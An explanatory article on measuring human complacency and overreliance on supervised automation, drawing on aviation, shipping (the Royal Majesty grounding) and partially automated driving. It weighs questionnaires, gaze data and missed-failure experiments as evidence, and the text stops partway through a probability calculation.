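# Measuring complacency and overreliance on automation: why gaze, distraction and secondary tasks are ambiguous evidence

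## What complacency and overreliance mean

Supervised automation is a system that does a task by itself while a person watches it and steps in when it fails. Examples include aircraft autopilots, ship navigation systems and the driving aids in many new cars. Automation complacency occurs when the person checks the system too little because they assume, without good reason, that it is working. Overreliance is the broader fault of depending on a system more than its performance and the stakes justify. Interest in both grew out of aviation safety work in the 1970s and 1980s and has since spread to shipping, driving and medicine.

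Calling someone complacent is a judgement that they should have looked more often and that a particular belief kept them from doing so. A film of the person at work doesn't show either of these things. Anyone measuring complacency has to infer it from what can be filmed or logged, so it matters exactly how they define it.

### A driver who must watch the road

A driver is on a motorway in a car that steers and controls its own speed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) and puts this car at Level 2, "partial automation". According to SAE Update (2022), the body's magazine, a Level 2 system controls speed and steering continuously under certain conditions, typically free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather. The driver monitors the system and manages the other aspects of safe driving. SAE's chart,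 reprinted in the magazine, states that the driver "must constantly supervise" these features, and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign, repeats SAE's rule that people using such features are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, tells drivers "You drive, you monitor" in its *Levels of Automation*.

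One level up, the duty changes. At Level 3 the system handles all aspects of driving, and the person has only to remain available to take over when the system can no longer operate. So a Level 2 driver who spends ten seconds reading a message has fallen short of the rule, while a Level 3 driver who does exactly the same may have done nothing wrong. Complacency always depends on a standard in this way. (What "constantly" should mean for someone who also has mirrors and road signs to look at is a harder question, and some researchers have tried to calculate an optimal rate of checking.)

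SAE Update observes, however, that advertising and carmakers' websites tend to present Level 2 technology as a convenience that reduces stress and relieves the monotony of driving. The latest systems also allow hands-free driving.

### Six terms, and how they come apart

Trust is an attitude, based on what the person expects from the machine. An early theory by Bonnie Muir, summarised in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), split trust into three expectations. The user expects the machine to be competent at its task, to keep behaving as it has before, and to carry the responsibility its designers gave it, so that the user can put less effort into that part of the job. For the driver, this might mean expecting the car to follow lane markings well, to take a bend the same way each day, and to handle the steering.

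People's reported trust in a machine doesn't always match how they use it. Drnec and colleagues cite research in which people reported high trust in an automated system but chose to run the task by hand. They also cite cases in which people who reported low trust kept using a poor system, particularly under a heavy workload. Self-confidence partly explains the mismatch, since a driver may think highly of the car's steering and still prefer their own.

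Reliance and compliance are behaviours. In research on alarms, reliance means treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. Drnec and colleagues use the word in this sense, though many writers use it for any use of automation. Compliance means doing what an alarm or recommendation calls for. Frequent misses lead people to monitor more, which lowers reliance, whereas frequent false alarms lead them to verify each alarm before acting, which lowers compliance.

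A made-up example shows how far apart the two can drift. Suppose the car covers 100 stretches of road, of which one contains a real hazard. The warning chime sounds for that hazard and also, needlessly, on nine harmless stretches. The chance that a chime signals a hazard (its positive predictive value) is

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{chime}) = \frac{1}{1+9} = 0.1,$$

while the chance that silence means safety (the negative predictive value) is

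$$P(\text{no hazard} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{90}{90} = 1.$$

A driver who has learned these odds will tend to hesitate when the chime sounds and assume there is no hazard when it is silent, so compliance is low and reliance is high. If the chime never sounded needlessly but missed half of all hazards, it would make sense to respond promptly when it sounded and keep watching for hazards when it was silent, so compliance would be high and reliance low.

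Overreliance means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. In the first version of the example, a driver who relies entirely on silence is not overrelying, because silence is always right. The same behaviour with the second chime would be overreliance. Drnec and colleagues use a separate term, over-compliance, for accepting every suggestion without confirming that it is valid.

Overreliance does not have to involve complacency. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people sorted characters into letters and numbers while also correcting the random movements of a marker on a screen. They could hand the sorting over to an automated aid. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, one third kept using the aid throughout a period when it was failing. That looks like overreliance, but a pilot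 could, in principle, watch the aid closely, see it make mistakes and leave it on anyway because correcting the marker took both hands. The pilot would be complacent only if they had stopped checking the aid.

Automation bias is using a machine's output as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information. It produces errors of commission, where the person acts on wrong output, and errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. Suppose the dashboard displays a speed limit of 110 km/h and a roadside sign shows 80. A driver who reads the dashboard and carries on at 110 has made an error of commission by neglecting the sign, even though they were paying attention to the machine.

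Automation bias and complacency are hard to distinguish in practice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to each. The distinction is still useful because detecting automation bias requires knowing what other information the person ignored, while detecting complacency requires knowing how well the person was watching the machine.

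Complacency requires both insufficient checking and an unjustified assumption behind it. A driver who has never trusted the car's steering, but who turns round because a child is choking, has left the automation unchecked without assuming anything about it. Gawron reports a similar pattern in aviation, from a study by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the major problem, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. Jones and Endsley counted over-reliance on automation as a separate reason. A driver can also make the assumption and still check, for example by watching the road out of habit while being quite sure the car will cope.

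### Where the word came from

"Complacency" entered the study of automation as a label for sorting incident reports. In August 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration and NASA agreed to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened the following April. According to Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, anyone who had seen or taken part in an event they thought dangerous could send in a confidential account. Staff removed the identifying details, then summarised and classified the rest so that a computer could eventually search it. The system received 1,464 reports in its first three months, about 62% of them from pilots and other aircrew, and a substantial fraction involved human error. Billings and colleagues listed increasing automation among the problems they planned to study.

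The ASRS coding manual, used to classify reports, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Prinzel, 2002, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*). This definition combines a feeling, a lapse in behaviour and a mistaken belief. An analyst could look for all three in a pilot's written account, but a researcher with only a recording of the pilot's behaviour would have much less evidence of the feeling and the belief.

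By 1981 the word "complacency" appeared so often in ASRS reports and accident analyses that Earl Wiener, a researcher on human factors in aviation, gave a paper asking whether it was useful for air safety. Wiener defined complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion" and, as Prinzel recounts, proposed that research on it begin so that countermeasures could be developed. Experiments followed, but two decades later Prinzel found little consensus on what complacency is or how best to measure it. Definitions still differ. The one in SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an aviation safety reference page, refers to satisfaction with one's own performance, while the one in the ASRS manual referred to the state of the system. The SKYbrary page also notes that some people dispute the use of the term.

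Parasuraman and Manzey offered a working definition of complacency that does not refer to a feeling. It has three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less than some standard or optimum, and the system's performance suffers as a result. This definition is much easier to use in a laboratory, where an experimenter can assign the monitoring task, set the standard for monitoring and observe the system's performance.

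It also classifies some cases differently from the ASRS wording. The driver with the choking child would meet all three conditions if the car then drifted out of its lane, even though no unjustified assumption was involved. A driver who ignored the road for an hour while the car happened to make no mistakes would not meet the third. Most people would call the second driver complacent but not the first. Combining the standard from the newer definition with the reason from the older one gives that result. Complacency is then checking automation less than a stated standard requires, because of an unjustified assumption that it is working. Harm is not part of this definition and can be assessed separately.

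### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Investigators apply these ideas after an accident, to explain why it happened. On 10 June 1995 the passenger ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

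The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to a loose antenna cable that had separated about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change. The ship drifted off its track for more than 34 hours while the map display showed it on course.

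During this time the officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, and the master telephoned or visited the bridge several times on the last evening. But the officers took the positions from the same GPS receiver, so the plotting could not reveal the fault. A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the board concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two. Later the second officer took no action when lookouts reported unexpected lights, and he told the master he had seen a buoy that he had not seen.

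The board's statement of probable cause opens with the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features of the integrated bridge system". It also lists poor training, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues. The word "complacency" does not appear in the statement. Parasuraman and Manzey, among others, later interpreted the accident as a case of complacency.

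This reading is reasonable, though the evidence for its parts is uneven. Seamanship had long set a clear standard of using at least two independent sources of position, and the officers' own testimony and the instrument evidence established that they fell short of it. The board also ruled out fatigue as a factor. It was more cautious about the belief behind the neglect, writing only that the officers "may have believed" a second source unnecessary after three and a half years of reliable GPS. The receiver was in the chart room behind the officers' console, its audible alarm lasted one second, and its warning appeared in very small characters, so even an officer who was not complacent could have missed the warning.

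### What researchers record instead

An experimenter cannot wait for ships to run aground, and cannot observe an unjustified assumption directly. Researchers therefore use proxies. A proxy is something observable that a researcher records in place of the thing they want to know about, as a teacher uses exam marks in place of learning. Work on complacency relies mainly on five:

- Missed failures: the experimenter makes the automation fail and records whether the supervisor notices, and how quickly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, did this with 40 people who tracked a target and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated routine looked after the system monitoring.
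- Gaze: a camera or eye tracker logs where the supervisor looks and for how long. For the driver, that means the share of time on the road ahead, the dashboard or a phone.
- Secondary tasks: the researcher records what else the person does while supervising, such as typing a message, or assigns an extra task and scores how well the person does it.
- Agreement with advice: where a machine makes recommendations, the researcher counts how often people follow them, especially the wrong ones.
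- Questionnaires: people rate statements about automation, and the researcher adds up a score.

The Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in the early 1990s, is an example of the last kind. Gawron reports that the developers gave its 20 items, each with a five-point answer, to 139 undergraduates and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items people tend to answer alike. The groups concerned general views of automation, confidence, reliance, trust and safety-related complacency. Another 175 students produced similar results. One item is about whether cash machines save people time compared with bank tellers. The name includes "potential" because the scale measures a disposition, and people can fill it in without ever having supervised a machine. In a later NASA experiment, researchers split 40 students at their median score into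 "high" and "low" complacency groups and compared how well each group monitored an automated system.

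## Why complacency cannot be seen directly

"This driver was complacent" sounds like something an observer saw. In fact it is a conclusion that rests on three separate claims:

1. The driver checked the automation at some particular rate.
2. A justified standard called for more checking than that.
3. The driver checked too little because they assumed, without good reason, that the car was coping.

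A camera can record only the first of these.

### Rate, standard and cause

Suppose a film from a Level 2 car on a motorway shows that the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds in every thirty. Two people who replay the film will get roughly the same numbers if they agree beforehand on what counts as a check, including whether a glance in the mirror does. They can apply the same rule to every driver, although a look at a display doesn't guarantee that the driver took anything in.

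They can't tell from replaying the film whether ten seconds is too long. That depends on how fast hazards develop, how often the car fails, what else the driver has to attend to and how bad a crash would be. An analyst can try to calculate the right rate from these quantities. Taking the standard from a rule book or professional custom is easier, but then someone has to show that the rule suited the situation.

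Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, distinguish "work-as-imagined", the job as rule-writers and designers picture it, from "work-as-done". One example is a study of anaesthetic teams using new technology to monitor patients on heart-lung bypass. Before each operation, the teams plugged in sensors, labelled channels and arranged readings on one screen, because otherwise they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call this the "normal" screen, although it was not the default. An inspector who took the default display as the standard would have marked the teams down for changes they needed to monitor the patient. Hollnagel and Dekker add that breaking the rules can be safer than following them, particularly in non-standard situations. This does not excuse the officers on the Royal Majesty, who gained nothing by ignoring their second navigation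 system, but it does mean that people can fall short of a written rule and still meet a justified standard.

The claim about cause is harder still, because it has several parts. The driver must have held the assumption, the evidence available to them must have failed to support it, and they must have been likely to look more often without it. Take the question of support. A driver who has made 300 trips without a failure can work out the highest failure rate per trip, $p$, that is still reasonably compatible with that record. Treating the trips as independent and using the conventional 5% cut-off,

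$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.01.$$

The driver has good evidence that the car fails on at most about one trip in a hundred, but little evidence that it never fails. The film would look the same whichever the driver believed.

It might also look the same if the driver had no particular belief about the car but had slept for four hours. Let $F$ stand for the film, $C$ for complacency and $T$ for tiredness, treated for simplicity as rival explanations. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after someone has watched the film:

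$$\frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(T \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(F \mid T)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(T)}.$$

If complacent drivers and tired drivers are equally likely to look away for ten seconds in thirty, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the film does not change the odds. An investigator who thought complacency three times as likely as tiredness before watching the film should still think so afterwards, but may well feel that the film confirmed it. Changing the odds requires evidence that is more likely in one state than the other, such as how many hours the driver had slept, or whether they began looking at the road more often after the car made an obvious mistake.

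### The folk-model objection

Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, think complacency is too loose an idea to explain anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation of behaviour that has passed into science without being made precise. Dekker and Woods (2002) had opened the dispute in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, though that paper was mainly about the practice of dividing up work by listing what people and machines are each better at. They argued that this practice cannot work because automation changes the job that people are left with.

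One of Dekker and Hollnagel's three complaints about folk models is that they replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that can be measured. SKYbrary lists some of the labels that writers have equated with complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness (roughly, losing track of what is going on). An investigator who concludes that an air traffic controller missed a conflict because of self-satisfaction has explained no more than one who blames complacency, because neither has described how the state arose or how it led the controller to miss the conflict.

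Another complaint is that folk models cannot be proved wrong. After an accident, it is easy to argue that the crew missed the fault because they were complacent, and that they must have been complacent because they missed the fault. No finding about the crew could disprove this, because the only evidence of complacency is the missed fault it is supposed to explain. The psychologist John Flach warned of this kind of circular reasoning in a 1995 article about situation awareness.

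The last complaint is that folk models get applied to situations they were never meant to cover, as has happened with complacency. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, describes a military inquiry into the death of a soldier who was parachuting for sport. The inquiry commented on an organisationally "complacent approach to safety, training and parachute operations". Here the word describes an organisation, and there is no automation to monitor. The consultancy also cites Gareth Lock's observation that the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an accident taxonomy, lists complacency as an adverse mental state but does not define it.

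Dekker and Hollnagel's proposal was to put less weight on uncertain states of mind and study the characteristics of people's performance.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied to both papers in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They described a large body of experiments on the three ideas in their title, and argued that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physiology and self-report, supplemented by computational models. They also argued that the ideas are distinct from performance and can be proved false. The distinction from performance answers the charge of circularity. Two pilots can fly the same approach equally well while one is close to overload, and if a researcher can show this with evidence other than how well they flew, then "high workload" means more than "flew badly".

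But the reply defends situation awareness, workload and trust, not complacency, which was the main example in Dekker and Hollnagel's paper. A successful defence of trust doesn't also defend complacency, because a person can trust a machine exactly as much as is warranted, whereas complacency by definition includes a fault.

The complaint about substitution has been much weaker since 2010, when Parasuraman and Manzey broke complacency into parts that an experimenter can measure. Laboratory claims about complacency can also be shown to be false. In the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, for instance, the automation's reliability affected how well people caught its failures when they had other tasks to do, but not when watching it was their only job. That result would contradict any theory that reliable automation always breeds complacency.

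Circularity is a harder problem, because Parasuraman and Manzey's definition counts behaviour as complacency only if the system's performance suffers. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) remark in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that inferring complacency only where an error has occurred seems somewhat circular, because the assumed outcome of complacency then helps to define it. The definition also doesn't require evidence of why the person looked away. The objection applies almost fully to accident investigations, which often have one event, no comparison group and a missed fault that everyone already knows about.

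Researchers who study AI systems have tried something close to Dekker and Hollnagel's remedy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adopts a definition of overreliance as a behaviour, "the actual action conducted", rather than a feeling or an attitude. Yet it also finds that definitions agree that overreliance is typically unintentional and emerges from misaligned trust or expectations. Both are claims about the user's mind, so someone who logs only the action still has to establish them or drop them from the definition and count deliberate and accidental cases alike.

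### Blame on the road

The dispute has practical consequences for drivers. In 2020, Arizona prosecutors charged the operator of an Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. Investigators have also named complacency or overreliance among the causes of other crashes involving automated cars.

In 2023, Chu and Liu asked in the journal *Ergonomics* whether research could support this use of the word. They reviewed the literature on complacency in driving automation and carried out a thematic analysis, which means grouping what the studies say under recurring themes. They then set out five challenges:

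- Researchers disagree about whether complacency is a problem of individuals or of whole systems.
- The existing evidence that drivers become complacent is uncertain.
- There are no valid measures specific to complacency.
- Short laboratory experiments cannot capture something that develops over a long time, so their results may not apply to ordinary driving.
- No effective intervention is aimed directly at preventing complacency.

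They concluded that current research does not justify using the concept in accident investigations and courts, and that misusing it would harm consumers. In their view, people who work in human factors have a responsibility to minimise its use and to defend drivers who rely on automation that is far from perfect.

The lack of a specific measure is the most basic of the five. Without one, researchers can't say how common complacency is, watch it grow over months of driving or tell whether a training course has reduced it. Writers can also easily imply that such a measure exists. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a 2024 paper, describes automation that hands back control when the driver-monitoring system detects that the operator "becomes complacent". The system can detect behaviour, for example the turning force of hands on the wheel, but not the belief behind it. According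 to the same passage, drivers can fool those sensors by placing objects on the wheel, so the system can get even the behaviour wrong.

The debate over situation awareness raises a similar question about individuals and systems. Dekker criticised the concept in 2015. Salmon, Walker and Stanton replied in *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) that Dekker had tacitly adopted one approach to it and was therefore bound to question the whole concept. They argue that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. On this view, the one-second alarm and the tiny warning on the Royal Majesty's receiver would be part of the failure to notice, rather than the background to a failure by the officers.

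Chu and Liu's warning about courts seems right. Negligence is broadly about whether someone fell below a standard of care, so a prosecutor can argue that a driver looked away for longer than a careful driver would have, without having to prove why the driver did so. Calling the driver complacent adds a claim about attitude, usually without adding evidence. The lack of a valid measure is a reason not to diagnose complacency in a particular person, but it doesn't justify a carmaker in assuming that its customers are alert.

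Other writers prefer changing the job to arguing about the driver's state of mind. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) cite with approval Chu and Liu's account of how operators get blamed, and propose a "cliff-edge" principle, under which designers restrain automation in safety-critical work until it can take over a task completely. Several safety experts interviewed for the Irish Times article *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* (2024) favoured keeping the driver steering while the automation guides gently in the background. Either approach would leave fewer people only monitoring the automation.

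### Asking the driver

The obvious way to find out what someone believed is to ask them, and sometimes this works rather well. The Irish Times describes a test in which almost 30% of drivers let a partly automated car run into an object in the road. In interviews afterwards, the drivers said they had seen the object coming and had trusted the car to deal with it until it was too late.

Video could not have supplied that explanation. The explanation suggests that these drivers made the unjustified assumption but still checked, so their error was overreliance and not complacency. The interviews may be unreliable, though, because the drivers were explaining a crash that had just happened, and "I trusted the car" is easier to say, and perhaps to believe, than "I froze".

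People are also poor judges of their own readiness. Psychologists at Macquarie University found that people using automated driving systems overestimated their situation awareness and readiness to respond (Downes, 2025, *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*). They recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving actively.

Researchers cannot identify complacency just by asking people whether they are complacent, because complacent people, by definition, think that all is well. If a researcher asks "Are you checking this system enough?", a well-calibrated supervisor and a complacent one will both say yes. To find out whose belief is unjustified, the researcher also needs information about the machine and about what each person knew of it.

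### Two questionnaires with the same name

Questionnaires avoid some of these problems by asking about general attitudes before anything has gone wrong. The best-known is the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale of 1993. According to Merritt and colleagues, its developers began with 100 statements about automation, which four readers familiar with the concept cut to 16, though Gawron gives the length as 20. Most of the statements concern trust in particular machines, such as automatic landing systems and medical scanners. Merritt and colleagues report that the items formed four groups, but many later researchers have added them all into one score.

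People with high complacency scores do sometimes monitor automation poorly. Gawron's review for MITRE describes an experiment with two 40-minute sessions a day apart, in which high scorers did worse at monitoring the automated system. They also did worse at a tracking task. This is odd if the scale identifies people who neglect automation, because that neglect should leave them more attention for other work.

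The participants' other questionnaires suggest an explanation. Complacency scores correlated at 0.596 with proneness to boredom and at 0.709 with everyday cognitive failures, or lapses of attention and memory. Squaring these correlations shows that the complacency scale shared about 36% of its variation with boredom proneness and about 50% with cognitive failures. This overlap is a problem of discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure should not merely register some other state. The paper reporting the experiment concluded that personality affects who succumbs to complacency, but the results could equally mean that absent-minded people do worse at most things that require attention.

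In 2019, Merritt and colleagues set out to replace the scale. They wrote ten new items that mention no particular technology. In many of them, respondents imagine being busy, since complacency seems to arise mainly when tasks compete for attention. They recruited 500 people through an online marketplace for small jobs, paid each 50 cents and kept 475 after removing careless or extreme responses.

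Merritt and colleagues also gave these people the 12 items of the 1993 scale that its developers had published. The answers did not fit the original four groups of items or a single overall score. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer the items in a group consistently, had been between 0.82 and 0.95 for the four groups in 1993. In the new sample it was 0.71 for confidence and below 0.40 for the other three. The missing items may explain some of the drop. Another likely reason is that the original analysis had only about seven people per item. Research that Merritt and colleagues cite found that factor analyses recover the correct grouping 40% of the time with five people per item and 60% with ten.

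The ten new items fell into two groups. One, which Merritt and colleagues called Alleviating Workload, is about using automation to reduce workload. The other, Monitoring, has statements such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". To see whether the scores predicted anything, the researchers asked the same people how often they would monitor automation in five imagined situations, on a scale from "never" to "constantly". The table gives some of the correlations.

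| Scale | Correlation with the 1993 scale | Correlation with how often people said they would monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 complacency-potential scale | – | −0.08 |
| Alleviating Workload (2019) | 0.54 | −0.07 |
| Monitoring (2019) | 0.05 | −0.38 |
| General tendency to trust machines | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| High expectations of automation | 0.38 | −0.25 |

People who thought monitoring was a waste of time said they would do less of it. Merritt and colleagues report this relationship in their summary as −0.42, which is the weight from a regression that also included the other two complacency scales. The plain correlation is −0.38. Adding the two new scales to a model that already contained the older questionnaires raised the share of variation it explained from 6% to 16%, and the gain came from the Monitoring items.

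This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same people, in one sitting, answered both the items about whether monitoring is worthwhile and the outcome questions about how much monitoring they would do. Some correlation between the two is almost guaranteed. Nobody in the study monitored anything. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend eye tracking and tests with real failures as the next step. They also caution that their respondents were mostly familiar with low-stakes automation, such as in-car navigation, and that professional pilots might answer differently.

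The outcome measure also doesn't specify how much monitoring each situation requires. Merritt and colleagues treat lower monitoring as higher complacency in every situation, including an imagined ride in a self-driving car. If that car needs no supervision, a passenger who would never monitor it is not complacent. The scale has a similar gap. "It's not usually necessary to pay much attention to automation when it is running" is a fair description of most lifts and washing machines, so agreeing with it is a fault only if the person has in mind a machine for which it is false.

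In the table, two questionnaires meant to measure the potential for complacency have a correlation of 0.05, which means they share about a quarter of one per cent of their variation. A researcher who used the 1993 scale and another who used the Monitoring items could both report results about "complacency-prone" people and be describing almost unrelated groups. Dekker and Hollnagel complained of much the same problem.

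Radley, in *Automation-Related Complacency into the 21st Century*, updated the 1993 items to cover technology in common use today and asked people how often they used it, to test whether familiarity goes with higher scores. In the University of Nottingham's *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, 90 people solved traffic-route problems with advice from an AI system that either explained its recommendations or did not. Explanations lowered the potential for complacency related to relieving workload, but not the potential to neglect monitoring. This supports treating the two as separate. It also raises a doubt about the word "potential", because a stable disposition should not change with what the system displayed during one experiment.

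### Stated trust and actual monitoring

Researchers can test trust questionnaires more simply, by asking people how far they trust a system and then recording how well they watch it. If the usual account of complacency is right, people who trust the system more should watch it less. Merritt and colleagues report that Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found this pattern, with higher subjective trust going with less effective monitoring. Other results fit the account less well. Drnec and colleagues described mismatches between trust and use, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites research showing that trust and reliance are not linearly related. In Merritt and colleagues' sample, the general tendency to trust machines accounted for only about 2% of the variation in how much people said they would monitor.

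Merritt and colleagues list Bagheri and Jamieson's 2004 work, which considered trust and monitoring behaviour together, among eye-tracking studies in which people who missed the automation's errors had also looked at it less. That supports a link between looking at the automation and detecting its errors. To show that trust explained how often each person looked, a study would need trust ratings that predicted it, preferably ratings taken before the failures.

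How much someone trusts a machine is probably only loosely related to how closely they watch it. Merritt and colleagues point out that other work can pull attention away from a machine even when trust in it is low. Someone who trusts a machine completely may still watch it because a supervisor is in the room. Trust ratings collected at the end of a session also reflect any failures the person noticed, so missing every failure may itself lead someone to report high trust.

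Even a perfect correlation between trusting a system more and watching it less would not establish complacency. Some people would be neglecting an unreliable system, while others would be sensibly leaving a reliable one alone. Telling them apart requires a record of how the system performed and a standard for how closely it needed watching.

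## Missed failures as evidence

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides when the automation fails and so knows exactly how it performed. The oldest way of measuring complacency relies on this knowledge and treats a missed failure or a late reaction as a sign of complacency. Unlike a questionnaire, it tests what people do. But people miss failures for many reasons, and the score is the same whichever reason applies.

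Early results disagreed. In the late 1980s, air traffic control planners expected computers to alert controllers to developing problems and suggest solutions. Some worried that controllers who relied on such aids would get worse at catching the aids' rare failures. *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested this by having people monitor simulated traffic with and without computer help, and found no lasting effect.

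### Four gauges and a green light

Four years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reported a large effect. A technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the main experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults did three tasks on one screen in a computer flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. They also watched four temperature and pressure gauges, whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale, for any pointer that shifted away from it.

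Participants did the first two tasks by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges. When the routine detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it in four seconds. When the routine missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault corrected itself.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant-reliability group, the routine caught 14 faults (88%) in every block for half the participants and 9 (56%) for the other half. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the routine stopped working for the last 20 minutes.

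Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that the two groups would perform equally at first and then diverge. They based this on Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that forms when someone first encounters a device and strengthens if they keep encountering it in the same way. The difference between the groups was not significant in the first block but was significant in all eleven later blocks. On average, the constant group caught about 33% of the routine's failures and the variable group about 82%. When the routine stopped working, the constant group improved but did not catch up. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable.

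These careful experiments rule out several mundane explanations. Both groups had been similarly good at spotting faults when they did the job by hand, and both reacted equally fast to the failures they caught. The efficient detection in the second experiment suggests that people could see the faults and knew what to do about them. The strongest evidence that people checked less than they should have, though not proof, comes from the other two tasks. The variable group caught far more failures without doing any worse at tracking or fuel management, so the constant group could probably have caught more with little harm to either task.

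Other details fit the idea of complacency less well. Within the constant group, whether the routine caught 88% or 56% of faults made no significant difference. At 56%, it left seven faults for the participant in every ten-minute block, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that all was well. Perhaps these participants didn't know how bad the routine was. A correct response made the pointer jump back to the centre and hold still, but an unnoticed fault went away by itself after ten seconds, so people who missed failures had little chance of learning about them.

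The instructions also gave participants competing priorities. Participants were to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but they also had to catch whatever the automated routine missed, since it was not completely reliable. Someone who only glanced at the gauges occasionally could reasonably claim to be following these instructions. Both groups had the same instructions, so this cannot explain the gap between them, but it makes it hard to say what score a conscientious participant should have achieved.

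### When the machine fails only once

Most automation fails far less often than twice in ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to ordinary conditions by including a single failure in each session, and participants who had other tasks to do still often missed it. But each session then yields only one hit or one miss, which is very little evidence about the individual participant.

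In 1999, De Waard and three colleagues used the same approach in a driving simulator. Twenty people drove an ordinary car and then a car on an "automated highway", where the system controlled the speed and could keep vehicles a quarter of a second apart. In one condition the system failed and drivers had to take over speed control to avoid coming within 0.1 metres of another vehicle, but half of them did not respond.

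Ten out of twenty is a worrying number whatever the cause, and it would matter to anyone designing such a road. It is a much less clear measure of complacency, because the researchers also recorded drivers' heart rates and ratings of how activated they felt, and found lower activation during automated driving. A drowsy driver and a trusting one would both have sat still, and a driver who saw the gap closing but wasn't sure whether braking would make things worse might have done the same.

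### Explaining the miss by the miss

Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about circular reasoning also applies in the laboratory, whenever a researcher scores people as complacent because they missed failures and then explains the misses by complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment with the gauges partly avoids this problem, because they changed only whether the routine's reliability was constant and predicted the result beforehand. Their prediction could have been wrong, as the worry about air traffic control was in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment. Their result, that constant reliability made people miss more failures, is therefore a real finding.

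Attributing the misses to a complacent state of mind requires further evidence. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues described their results as the first evidence of the performance consequences of complacency "unconfounded by other factors", which they listed as trading accuracy for speed, differences in initial ability, the number of faults, effort taken from the other tasks, and the experimenter's influence. They did not list a change in how much evidence people wanted before pressing a key. The experiment also had no separate measure of a complacent mindset, so its results could also reflect a reluctance to respond.

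Records of where people looked could help show whether they missed failures because they checked too little. If participants who missed failures had looked at the gauges as often as everyone else, insufficient checking could not be the reason. Eye-tracking studies of air traffic controllers who missed a conflict have looked for this pattern. Even a sound result about two groups doesn't justify calling a particular member of either group complacent.

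### Other ways to miss a failure

Some failures are harder to see than others. Another experiment in the 1992 report introduced small errors into whichever task the computer was doing and asked participants to report them after each block. People reported 50% of the errors when the automation was tracking the target, 40% when it was monitoring the gauges and only 25% when it was managing the fuel. The fuel errors were pumps switching off late, which may well be harder to notice than the slow drifts of the target in the tracking task, so the lower rate is weak evidence of greater complacency. Participants also had to remember what they had seen until the end of the block, so some of the misses may have been lapses of memory.

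Luck matters as well. Suppose a fault stays visible for ten seconds, as in the gauge experiment, and a supervisor looks at the gauges at regular intervals of $T$ seconds, recognising any fault that is there. For intervals longer than ten seconds, the chance of catching a fault is

$$P(\text{catch}) = \frac{10}{T}.$$

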